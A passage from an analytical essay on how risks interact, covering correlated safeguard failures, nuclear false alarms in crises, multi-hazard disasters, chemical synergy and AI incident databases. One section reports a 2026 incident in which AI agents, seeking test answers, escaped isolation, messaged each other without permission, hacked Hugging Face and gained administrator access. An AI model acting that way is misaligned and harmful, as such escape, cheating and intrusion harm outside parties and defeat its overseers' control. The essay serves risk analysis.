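With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the monitoring software's failure rate runs from about 0.12 to 0.54. If the 5% is treated as exact, the ratio lies between about 2.4 and 10.9. If the two safeguards were independent, six or more double failures in 20 cases would occur in only about one in 3,000 such records. The assessor can be confident that the failures are dependent, but not about how strong the dependence is.

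That confidence is justified only if the records are complete. US nuclear plants must by law report specified events, but AI companies' records may be less complete. If the companies recorded every double failure but only half of the cases in which the isolation alone failed, the true count would be 6 in 34 and the ratio about 3.5.

Both safeguards failed in six cases, and none of them led to a catastrophe. The chance that such a double failure leads to catastrophe could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 39% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gave 26% for ten clear years.

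The ratio also doesn't apply directly to M (loss of control) and W (conflict), because both safeguards protect against M and the count doesn't include wars. A ratio of 6 isn't possible for M and W, since their marginal probabilities limit it to 5. The lower figure of 2.4 would be possible and would make q about 0.048, but using it would require a transport assumption between two very different pairs of events.

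### False alarms during a crisis

One model combines a technical failure with an international conflict. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because it wrongly believed that the other had attacked. For such a war to start, leaders must believe a false alarm, which they are more likely to do during a crisis.

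The model follows the American warning procedure. A signal from one sensor prompts a first conference, where operators look for an innocent explanation. If another type of sensor confirms the signal, they call a second conference to assess the threat. Only a convincing threat leads to a third conference, where the president decides whether to launch. From 1977 to 1983, each year had between 43 and 255 first conferences and either zero or two second conferences. No alarm is known to have reached the third stage in the United States.

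In Barrett and colleagues' model, leaders in calm periods consider launching only when they have both satellite and radar evidence, but in a crisis one unresolved signal can be enough. This is based partly on the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that the US warning command gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of these justified high confidence in an attack. A crisis could provide the intelligence warning, and a single faulty sensor could then provide the second.

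The procedure therefore produces a positive interaction contrast. This kind of war can't start without a false alarm, and outside a crisis the alarm has to pass a stricter test. During a crisis, the hundred or so signals a year that operators normally dismiss become dangerous if operators can't explain them in time.

The main inputs show how little the model has to work with:

- The annual probability of a US–Russian crisis is between 0 and 0.06, most likely 0.02. The middle figure counts the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in 50 years.
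- A crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days, depending on whether one counts the leaders' confrontation over Cuba or the whole military alert.
- False alarms are as frequent as they were in the United States from 1977 to 1983. The US warning command has not released such figures since the mid-1980s.
- For steps that have never failed, such as the decision not to launch, the model begins with a flat prior and updates it on the few known cases.

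By drawing 10,000 random combinations of inputs like these, Barrett and colleagues obtained the following annual probabilities:

| Assumption about calm periods | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods too | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The two means imply that crises account for about half of the risk. Under the model's inputs, crises take up an average of only about 0.6 days per year, so a day of crisis would be several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day. This estimate of the interaction is based on an assumed procedure and a handful of judgments, without any observed war.

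The range is also very wide, with an upper end 350 times its lower end in the first row and 5,000 times in the second. Most of this width comes from steps with almost no historical data. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion on which false warnings led a leader to consider an immediate launch, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. With a flat prior, one such case without a launch gives an average launch probability of one in three. Walley's imprecise model, with s = 2, gives a range from zero to two in three. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of their method may be most obvious here.

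They check their result against the historical record. No inadvertent war occurred in the 37 years from 1975, which is consistent with an annual risk of up to about 8% at 95% confidence. The model's means are well below that, but very different models would pass the same test. They also note that their median is close to Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% for the annual risk of nuclear war from all causes. But they took their crisis probabilities from Hellman, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

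The model estimates the danger of a false alarm during a crisis, but it assumes that crises and false alarms occur independently. A crisis could make false alarms more frequent, because forces on high alert move about more and give the other side more to misread. Barrett and colleagues mention another exception, that terrorists could time an attack to coincide with a crisis. Either exception would raise the risk.

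They also found that halving the number of false alarms would reduce the estimated risk by less than half. This is because each harmless alarm is evidence that operators catch alarms, so a shorter record of alarms gives less reassurance. A simpler version, with invented figures, makes the effect clearer. Suppose there have been n serious alarms in 40 years and none caused a war. The alarm rate is n/40 per year, and a flat prior makes the average chance that an alarm causes a war 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the two gives

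Estimated wars per year = n / (40 × (n + 2))

The estimate is 0.0125 for 2 near misses, 0.0227 for 20 and 0.0248 for 200. A hundred times as many near misses only roughly doubles the estimate, because each one is evidence both that alarms are common and that people survive them.

Some comparisons between policies are more informative than the totals. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. In the model, this lowers the median risk from 0.009 to 0.003 if leaders might launch in calm periods, and from 0.003 to 0.0003 if they would launch only in a crisis. The second reduction is proportionally larger because short decision times make an unexplained signal so dangerous in a crisis.

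### The OpenAI incident of 2026

Safety researchers can now examine an AI incident for similar combinations of failures. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as *agents*, which can take a long series of actions on a computer to complete a task. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet, communicated with one another without permission and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

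OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat as a main cause of the incident. The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks. They obtained credentials and some private data, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the activity on their systems.

The first signs had come two months earlier, when an agent left a message for others during a training run on 12 May and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the affected service, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents had regained internet access and a way to exchange messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*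 (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

At least two safeguards, one meant to keep the agents off the internet and the other to keep them apart, failed because both depended on the same internal software service. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would therefore have understated the chance of both failing.

The failures of different agents were also dependent, because agents shared what they found and a gap discovered by one became available to the rest. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents using the message board at about 1,200, but they can't count as 1,200 independent tests of OpenAI's security. Machines such as generators don't share discoveries in this way, so an alpha factor estimated from their failures could badly understate how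 often AI agents defeat safeguards together.

The tasks were another shared cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that the agents rarely gave up and that some took greater risks as they spent more effort on tasks they could not solve. It also found that one training run had rewarded earlier forms of cheating, which may have made this behaviour more likely.

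The test resembled one of the NRC's windowed events, because OpenAI had already deliberately switched off one safeguard when others failed. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had run the models without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers, in order to measure the models' full ability. The incident therefore doesn't show how often those filters would have failed along with the isolation, which someone estimating the risk from a publicly available model would need to know.

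Three outside investigators also examined the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

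That week includes the break-in but leaves out most of the time when the barriers were failing and no break-in followed. An assessor needs data from those other weeks to estimate how often the first failures lead to the next, just as the invented count included all 20 isolation failures, not just the 6 that went further. For May and June, the public has only OpenAI's own account.

The incident is evidence about M because a misaligned system operated outside its developer's control for several days, although on a small scale. It should affect an assessor's estimate of how often safeguards against M fail together, and perhaps of P(M). It contains no example of W, so it offers no direct evidence on whether conflict makes loss of control more likely or more deadly.

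### When several developers share a cause

More incidents would help only if the assessor knew which of them had the same cause. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the outside evaluator Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. That description does not show that the incidents are independent, because separate events can have a common cause, as when the same faulty part stops generators at two plants in different years.

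Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance each year of running a test in which a model reaches real systems by mistake (all figures here are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance that all three developers have one in the same year is 0.1%. Now suppose they all hire the same outside evaluator, which has an 8% chance each year of setting up its tests wrongly for everyone, and other causes account for the rest of each developer's 10%. The chance that all three fail in the same year is then about 8%, or 80 times as high, although each developer's own chance of failing is still 10%.

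If three developers lost control of their tests in one year because of the same mistake, an engineer using the alpha-factor method would record one event of size three. Someone who recorded three independent failures would overestimate how often developers lose control of their tests for unrelated reasons, and would miss the dependence between the failures.

The cause also determines where the evidence applies. A misconfigured test would reveal dependence between companies that share an evaluator. That dependence would disappear once the configuration was corrected, and it would not affect an army that never used the evaluator. A tendency to cheat that models acquire in training could appear wherever developers train models in similar ways, including for military use. Incident reports would need to distinguish these causes, just as alpha factors for reactors are broken down by cause.

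According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Weakness or resilience

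People can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. If a hurricane weakens just before reaching a city, one resident may decide that the city was lucky and another that hurricanes are less dangerous than forecasters claim. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations tend to draw the second conclusion, mistakenly. Managers count a near miss as a success, so they feel safer and overlook the warning.

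In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures and gave one group an additional paragraph about near misses. They also had students run a simulated vehicle day by day, using estimates of possible wheel damage. The design separates the calculated risk from the risk people feel. Dillon and Tinsley propose that near-miss information lowers the felt risk, which leads people to take chances that the calculated risk doesn't justify.

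Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested whether people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Their settings included an approaching hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. Describing the same event differently can therefore change how people behave.

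These experiments show that people often react wrongly, but an assessor still needs to know the right reaction. Tinsley and colleagues study cases in which chance prevented the disaster and exclude last-minute rescues. This distinction matters because luck may not be repeated, while a safeguard's success is some evidence that it will work again. *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, likewise sorts near misses in cybersecurity partly by whether a person or a system stopped the attack.

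Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company's security is equally likely to be strong or weak:

| | Strong security | Weak security |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets past the first barrier | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| The last barrier then stops it | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Near miss (both of these happen) | 0.045 | 0.24 |

Learning of a near miss raises the assessor's probability that security is weak from 0.50 to 0.84. Near misses are over five times as common under weak security, mainly because the first barrier fails so often.

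But if she had already accounted for an agent getting past the first barrier, she learns only that the last barrier held. That is more likely under strong security, so her probability of weak security falls. If it was 0.50 just before she heard the news, it falls to 0.40. If the agent stopped only because a power cut happened to shut the system down, she learns nothing about the last barrier, and the probability stays at 0.50.

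A near miss should raise a risk estimate when it reveals that early safeguards fail more often than expected. It should lower the estimate when people already knew about the early failure, but a later safeguard worked and is likely to be in place next time.

The Hugging Face incident gives reason to raise some estimates and, more weakly, to lower others. Few people had evidence that agents would combine to defeat a developer's isolation, so the fact that they did should raise estimates of M. Hugging Face's success in stopping the intrusion is a small reason to lower estimates of the harm that follows, at least for targets with capable security staff. The damage was also limited because the agents were seeking test answers, but this should not reassure anyone. That aim came from the task they had been given, and agents with another aim might have used the same access differently.

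A near miss involving both M and W would raise the estimate of q, because it would show that the two can coincide, and lower the estimate of r, because no catastrophe followed. Suppose the assessor thinks q is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.05 per year, and r equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. In the following year, a conflict coincides with a loss of control, but no catastrophe follows. Her average for q rises from 0.035 to about 0.041, and her average for r falls from 0.35 to about 0.32. These changes largely offset each other, so the average extra risk from the interaction, q × IC, rises only from about 0.0095 to 0.0098.

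The total risk is almost unchanged after what would have been the most alarming year on record. But the case for preventing the two risks from coinciding would be stronger, because they would now seem likely to coincide more often.

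## Historical disasters with more than one cause

Past disasters provide more evidence than near misses about how much harm two causes do in combination. Near misses can show which safeguards fail together, but the worst harm did not happen. Many past disasters had several causes, and researchers have begun to check whether such disasters do more damage than the total their causes would have done separately.

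### Wet ash at Pinatubo

On 15 June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted while Typhoon Yunya was crossing the same island. In *Building Damage Caused by the Mount Pinatubo Eruption of June 15, 1991*, Spence, Pomonis and colleagues report that the official death toll a month later was 320. Officials thought most of the victims had died when roofs collapsed under wet ash.

Other counts of the Pinatubo deaths differ. Massey University's *Mt Pinatubo* attributes 189 deaths to collapsing buildings. Wolfe and Hoblitt, of the US Geological Survey (USGS), estimate that the eruption killed 200 to 300 people, while USGS's *FIRE and MUD* counts about 250 deaths, plus a hundred in later mudflows. USGS's *Pinatubo 1991* gives a total of 847 deaths, "a large proportion" of them from roof collapse. Nobody performed the autopsies that would have settled how many people died from roof collapse.

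Spence and colleagues cite a density of 400 to 700 kg per cubic metre for dry ash and say that saturation with rain adds 50 to 100%. They surveyed 51 buildings in Castillejos, a town 27 km from the volcano where about 20 cm of ash fell, and found that 17 had partly or completely collapsed. Roofs in typhoon areas are designed mainly to keep wind from lifting them, and few could carry 200 kg per square metre.

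Suppose a roof fails at 150 kg per square metre, the dry ash on it weighs 120, and rain adds 80. The roof would survive the dry ash alone, and rain without ash would run off, but together they bring the roof down. Although the weights only add, the chance of collapse is 0 with either cause alone and 1 with both, so the interaction contrast (IC) is as large as it can be. For a roof that fails at 100, the contrast is zero because the dry ash alone would bring it down.

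How many of the real roofs were of each kind depends on the density of the ash. An editors' note to the same study reports much heavier samples from Clark Air Base, on the other side of the volcano:

| Source of the density | Load from 20 cm of dry ash (kg per square metre) | Load from 20 cm of wet ash |
|---|---|---|
| General range cited by Spence and colleagues | 80 to 140 | 120 to 280 |
| Samples from Clark Air Base | 240 to 320 | 300 to 400 |

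With the first set of figures, rain could easily have determined whether roofs collapsed, but with the second, 20 cm of dry ash would already have overloaded most of them. PreventionWeb claims that the roof failures "would not have happened without the typhoon", which is plausible only if the ash was light or if much less of it would have fallen on the towns in dry weather.

There is evidence for the latter. AccuWeather's *Volcano vs typhoon* quotes the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center, which found that the storm's winds spread ash over land when it would otherwise have gone out to sea. The storm also made it harder to respond. People normally shovel ash off their roofs, but Spence and colleagues report that most were too afraid to go up in the rain, lightning and falling ash, and that wet ash is hard to shovel.

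The death toll alone cannot establish superadditivity, which also depends on three tolls that nobody observed: for the eruption in dry weather, for the typhoon without an eruption, and for that day with neither. If the last is zero and the typhoon alone would have killed 20 people (an invented figure), the contrast depends on how many people the eruption would have killed in dry weather. If it would have killed 100, the contrast is 320 − 100 − 20 = 200 deaths. If it would have killed 300, the contrast is zero. Spence and colleagues judge that the impact would have been "considerably less" without the typhoon, and the three mechanisms make a positive contrast very likely.

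### What the global disaster record contains

One well-understood case doesn't show how common such interactions are, so researchers have turned to EM-DAT, an international database of disasters. It includes an event if at least 10 people died, at least 100 were affected, or the government declared an emergency or asked for international help.

Lee, White and colleagues (2023), in *Reclassifying historical disasters*, examined 16,535 disaster records from 1900 to 2023. They counted an event as multi-hazard if its record listed a second natural hazard in a field for "associated" disasters, such as a landslide after a flood. They classified 3,158 events (19%) as multi-hazard, and these events caused 59% of the economic losses. The average multi-hazard event therefore caused about six times the economic loss of the average single-hazard event.

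That is more than the doubling expected if the costs of two equal hazards simply added up, but it does not establish strong superadditivity. Lee and colleagues did not compare the pairs with the sum of their parts, and a violent storm is both more destructive and more likely to cause a flood than a mild one. Deaths also show the opposite pattern, with about 93% occurring in single-hazard events. Recording habits explain part of this. The first flood in the data with an associated hazard dates from 1988, and most flood deaths occurred earlier, so the older floods count as single-hazard events even if other hazards accompanied them.

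Jäger, de Ruiter and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *What can we learn about multi-hazard impacts from global disaster records?* They used 5,868 records from 2000 to 2018 and added a second rule for finding pairs, which links two records in the same country if their areas overlap by at least 50% and they began within three months of each other. This grouped the records into 4,636 events, of which 35% were multi-hazard. The multi-hazard events involved 61% of all hazards and accounted for 78% of the damage and 69% of the deaths. When Lee and colleagues' rule is applied to the same records, multi-hazard events make up 26% of events and account for 57% of the damage and 49% of the deaths.

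Jäger and colleagues then compared the average impact of a pair with the sum of the averages for its two hazards when each struck alone. Only eight combinations of hazards and type of impact had at least 50 observations:

| Pair | Impact | Pair compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two floods in succession | Deaths | Higher |
| Two floods in succession | People affected | Higher |
| Extreme wind and flood | Damage | No significant difference |
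| Extreme wind and flood | Deaths | No significant difference |
| Extreme wind and flood | People affected | Lower |
| Flood and landslide | Deaths | Lower |
| Flood and landslide | People affected | No significant difference |
| Earthquake and landslide | People affected | No significant difference |

Two of the eight pairs did more harm than the sum of the two hazards' separate harms, two did less, and four showed no clear difference. No pair did significantly less harm than either hazard alone, which is a much weaker finding than superadditivity.

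Each result has a good physical explanation. A first flood can saturate the soil and weaken buildings before the second arrives. Wind mostly damages roofs while water damages lower floors, so their costs may simply add. The shortfall in people affected by wind and flood probably arises because a person already affected by the wind can't be counted again when the water rises. The same limit applies to deaths and to a global catastrophe.

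The statistics are fragile, however. A few enormous disasters dominate the averages, and in 9 of the 16 datasets the average was higher than 95% of the individual values. Jäger and colleagues also used a strict test, counting a difference as significant only if two confidence intervals did not overlap, so there could be a large interaction in either direction even where they found "no significant difference".

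The comparison with the sum can also mislead. EM-DAT records a lone landslide only if it meets the database's criteria, but a landslide after a flood can appear in the flood's record however small it was. The recorded lone landslides are therefore probably worse than the flood-related ones, which inflates the sum and could explain the shortfall in deaths.

The bias could be in the opposite direction for successive floods. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all single floods strike crowded river plains and affect 100,000 people each, while the rest strike elsewhere and affect 10,000 each. The average single flood then affects 55,000 people, so two would be expected to affect 110,000. If floods come in quick succession only on the plains, the average pair affects 200,000 people, nearly double the expected total, even though neither flood made the other worse. Jäger and colleagues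 wanted to control for such differences in exposure, but EM-DAT doesn't contain the information.

### European floods

*Compounding hazards increase flood economic losses across Europe* (Ronco, Tilloy and colleagues, 2026) has better data on a narrower question. It examined 1,349 floods between 1981 and 2020 and counted a flood as compound if any of these had occurred in the same small region shortly before or during it: very wet conditions, drought or a windstorm within 56 days, or a heatwave or cold spell within 14 days. By this rule, 959 floods were compound and 390 were not.

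Compound floods cost about 186 billion euros in total and the others about 19 billion. Dividing by the number of floods gives averages of roughly 194 million and 49 million euros, a ratio of 3.9. The Brussels Times' *Rising compound flood events in Europe drive economic losses 2.8x higher* gives a smaller ratio. The costliest 1% of floods were all compound.

Ronco and colleagues count only flood losses, so their comparison is closer to an interaction contrast than it first appears. A drought without a flood causes no flood losses, so its separate effect is zero by definition. The interaction contrast is therefore the loss from a flood with a drought minus the loss from the same flood without one.

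The floods behind the ratio of 3.9 may differ in size. A flood that covers many regions is more likely to coincide with a heatwave or a storm in one of them, and it also costs more. Ronco and colleagues acknowledge this and compare floods of similar extent. They find that the effect is clearest for local floods and may be diluted in very large ones. In a separate analysis of regions, those with a more complex mix of hazards had higher losses even after controlling for flood size and the population's vulnerability. The evidence therefore supports a positive interaction, though the true ratio is probably lower than 3.9.

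### The 1918 influenza and the First World War

None of these studies includes a war. The best-known case of a war coinciding with another global disaster is the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, which began in the last year of the First World War. Estimates of its death toll range from about 17 million to 100 million, and 50 million is a common figure.

The war gave the virus many opportunities to spread. The United States crowded recruits into large training camps and then into troopships. By the War Department's count, influenza sickened more than a million men, about a quarter of the army, and nearly 30,000 died before reaching France. In September 1918, Philadelphia went ahead with a huge parade to sell war bonds even though influenza was already in the city, and within days patients overwhelmed its hospitals.

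The biologist Paul Ewald has suggested that the First World War made the 1918 influenza virus deadlier. People with severe influenza usually stay at home and infect few others, which favours mild strains. On the Western Front, the sickest soldiers travelled on crowded trains to crowded hospitals, so severe strains could spread as well as mild ones.

The evidence against the war having a large effect on the 1918 influenza pandemic comes from places away from the fighting. Neutral Spain lost roughly 1% of its population, a higher share than Britain or the United States, and India had more deaths than any other country. The pandemic killed unusually many young adults in neutral countries too, so trench life cannot fully explain that pattern. Local policy could also matter more than the war. American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa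 let in an infected ship from New Zealand and lost about a fifth of its people.

These comparisons suggest that being at war did not make a country's own epidemic much deadlier. But they don't show what the pandemic would have been like in a world at peace, because a strain that troopships spread, or that evolved in military hospitals, would have reached Spain as well. The countries also differed in poverty, which probably accounts for much of India's toll.

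If influenza did not change the number of people the war killed directly, those deaths cancel out, and the contrast equals the pandemic's actual death toll minus the toll it would have had in peacetime. The actual toll is uncertain by tens of millions, and nobody knows the peacetime toll. If the war increased influenza deaths by a tenth, bringing them to 50 million, the contrast would be about 4.5 million, which is far too small to detect in totals this uncertain. The case gives good reason to believe that war worsens other disasters through several mechanisms, but it provides no usable estimate of their combined size.

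### A base rate from chemical mixtures

Toxicologists can do what historians can't, which is to expose some organisms to one chemical, some to another and some to both. Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, reviewed experiments of this kind on three groups of pollutants and counted how often a pair was *synergistic*, meaning more harmful than predicted:

| Type of chemical | Pairs tested | Share synergistic |
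|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 194 | 7% |
| Metals | 21 | 3% |
| Antifoulants (used to keep ships' hulls clean) | 136 | 26% |

Together that is about one pair in seven. *Investigation of the Synergistic Toxicity of Binary Mixtures of Pesticides and Pharmaceuticals* also cites studies in which synergy was relatively rare, at around 5%.

The prediction in Cedergreen's review uses a rule called *concentration addition*, which treats one chemical as if it were a diluted form of the other. Suppose 10 mg of chemical A per litre harms half the animals in a tank, and so does 40 mg of chemical B. The rule predicts that 5 mg of A with 20 mg of B will also harm half of them, because each amount is half of what that chemical would need alone. Cedergreen counts a pair as synergistic only if it does the same harm at half the predicted concentrations or less, which here means at most 2.5 mg of A with 10 mg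 of B.

Concentration addition adds doses, while the interaction contrast adds probabilities of harm. The two can give different results even when a chemical is mixed with itself. If one dose harms 2% of animals, two doses harm 50%, and unexposed animals are unharmed, the interaction contrast is 0.50 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.46. Under concentration addition, there is no synergy, because the second dose is just more of the same chemical. The soaked roofs at Pinatubo would not count as synergy either, because the water only added its weight to that of the ash.

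So synergy can be rare in Cedergreen's sense while superadditive harm is common. The reverse can happen at high doses, where one chemical alone already harms nearly every animal, so the other can add little harm. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* notes that toxicologists use more than one reference model. One of them, Bliss independence, combines probabilities and is closer to the contrast.

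Someone assessing AI risk could apply such a base rate to ten routes, which form 45 pairs. Knowing nothing else about the routes, they might expect about 3 strong interactions at the pesticide rate, or about 12 at the antifoulant rate. Either estimate would help correct an assumption that all 45 pairs interact strongly, or that none do. But the rate varies almost ninefold among three groups of pollutants, and there is no obvious reason to prefer any of them as a model for AI.

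A base rate also describes a pair about which we know only that it belongs to the group. People discuss M (loss of control) and W (an AI-enabled conflict) together because they can already see ways one might worsen the other. That should raise the probability of an interaction above the base rate, though toxicologists may have chosen some of their pairs for similar reasons. The percentages count interactions above a threshold but don't give their sizes, which the government in the invented example needs.

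### Which disasters get remembered

Toxicologists record experiments in which nothing unusual happens, but people rarely record hazards that coincided without doing unusual harm. Pinatubo is famous partly because the typhoon arrived on the day of the eruption, while hardly anyone remembers a storm that passed harmlessly over a mildly active volcano.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose two hazards coincide 100 times and make each other worse in 10 of those cases. If people remember 9 of those 10 cases but only 9 of the other 90, the hazards will have made each other worse in half of the cases they remember, compared with a true rate of one in ten. A list of famous compound disasters therefore shows that strong interactions are possible but gives almost no evidence of how often they occur.

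Databases reduce this problem but don't remove it. Jäger and colleagues mention that a tropical cyclone struck Haiti just after the August 2021 earthquake but does not appear in EM-DAT. Compilers also differ in what they count as a combination. According to *Disasters classification in a compound event perspective*, compound events make up more than half of the disasters in a US database for every type except wildfires, but less than half in EM-DAT for every type except storms.

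EM-DAT's entry criteria create a bias in the opposite direction. If a storm and a flood would each have killed six people, neither would qualify by deaths alone, but the pair would qualify with twelve. The database can therefore include mild pairs while omitting the mild single events they should be compared with. This makes single hazards look more severe on average, and interactions look weaker.

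These records also contain no example of the outcome at issue, because no disaster in them destroyed the people who keep them. This is true whatever effect the anthropic shadow has on estimates of frequency. The missing example matters because losses are so unevenly distributed. A handful of disasters determine the averages in Jäger and colleagues' data, and one event larger than any yet recorded could completely change the comparison between pairs and sums.

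### Carrying the figures over to AI

To use any of these figures for M and W, an assessor needs a transport assumption. The European floods offer the most convenient number. Suppose that a conflict multiplies the danger from an uncontrolled AI system as much as a second hazard appears to multiply the losses from a flood, by 3.9. The chance of catastrophe from M then rises from 0.05 to 0.195 during a conflict. Adding 0.03 for the conflict itself gives r = 0.225, so the interaction contrast is 0.145. If q, the probability that both occur, is 0.05, the total risk is

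0.011 + 0.05 × 0.145 = 0.018

which is below the 0.03 at which the invented government would pay for its safety programme.

This calculation assumes that the multiplier is the same in both settings. If it may differ by a factor of three either way, it lies between 1.3 and 11.7, and the total lies between about 0.012 and 0.038, a range that includes the government's threshold of 0.03. The total reaches that threshold at a multiplier of 8.6, so the flood data no longer support a decision against the programme once the assessor allows a difference of more than a factor of about 2.2.

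A difference of less than 2.2 would be an extremely strong assumption. The flood ratio compares average losses in euros, while the AI calculation needs a ratio between probabilities of a global catastrophe. Floods are worse after a drought because hard soil absorbs less water, and conflict between states has no equivalent mechanism. Even among natural hazards, the combined effect ranges from less than the sum of the separate effects to more than it, so an assessor who wouldn't apply the result for successive floods to a flood and a landslide has little reason to apply it to AI.

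Particular mechanisms are easier to defend than ratios. At Pinatubo, the storm kept people from clearing their roofs, and in 1918, the war led officials to accept public health risks they might have refused in peacetime. With AI, a war could similarly occupy the people who would otherwise contain a runaway system, or persuade a government to keep using it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that other interactions let institutions absorb or contain a disruption, and that one consequential action could do great damage without a long chain of failures. Someone who expects such an abrupt catastrophe should give the historical cases very little weight.

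Assuming only that the same mechanism operates is a much weaker transport assumption. It supports putting r above 0.08, the value at which M and W do not interact, but does not indicate how far above. Two of the eight comparisons by Jäger and colleagues came out below the sum, so an assessor who assumes a non-negative contrast for M and W should be able to name the mechanism behind it.

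## Co-occurring risks in AI incident databases

Several organisations collect public reports of AI failures, and their databases list thousands of incidents. Researchers could use these to count how often two AI risks occur together, but many give each incident only one risk label, so their counts can't show any overlap. The databases also leave out nearly all the times people used AI and nothing went wrong. Without those, nobody can tell whether two risks coincide more often than chance would predict.

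### What each database counts

The *AI Incident Database* (AIID) relies on volunteers, who send in news articles, legal filings and other reports for human editors to review. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) describe two further AIID categories in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. An *issue* is a harm that has not happened yet, and a *variant* is a new event with much the same causes and harms as an incident already listed. A count of incidents may therefore understate how often the same failure recurs.

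The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the largely automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in which language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. The monitor defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near harm that the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists as an incident might therefore be only a hazard in the OECD monitor.

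The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository uses human reviewers. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) quote the repository's definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. They point out that harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in either AIAAIC or the AIID. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is about these harms.

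Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection, RiskNet. They started from about 683 million news records and used language models to find AI risks. They kept an article as an incident report only if it identified an actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. They then grouped the articles that seemed to describe the same event.

| Collection | What it counts | Size |
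|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near harms | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Harms (incidents) and plausible future harms (hazards) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| AIAAIC repository | Sudden public disruptions, losses, emergencies and crises | Over 4,500 reports, some about the same incident |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents involving AI, algorithmic or automated systems | 1,498 incidents |
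| RiskNet | News events with an identifiable actor, AI system, and time or place | 54,386 incidents |

These sizes cannot be added together because the collections draw on many of the same news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor, then removed duplicates and any OECD monitor events that had caused no harm, which left 9,001 incidents.

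### One label per incident

Allmendinger and colleagues then gave each incident exactly one of 24 risk types. When several types could apply, the first criterion in their coding rules was who or what drove the event. An incident belongs under malicious use if a person deliberately used AI to do harm, and under misinformation or system failure if the system went wrong by itself.

If an army launched an AI-guided weapon that then stopped obeying its operators, the event would involve both M (a misaligned system out of control) and W (an AI-enabled conflict), but the coder would have to choose one. The finished data would therefore show no overlap between M and W, however often they coincided. The OpenAI test incident of July 2026 could count as a system pursuing its own goals or as a risk from several interacting agents, but not as both. A single label was enough for Allmendinger and colleagues,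 who wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about each type of risk, but it means their data can't be used to estimate q.

The MIT tracker has the same limitation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) lists the number of incidents in each of the tracker's seven domains, from 567 for malicious actors and 314 for system failures down to 24 for socioeconomic and environmental harms. These counts add up to 1,498, the total number of incidents, so each incident is assigned only one domain.

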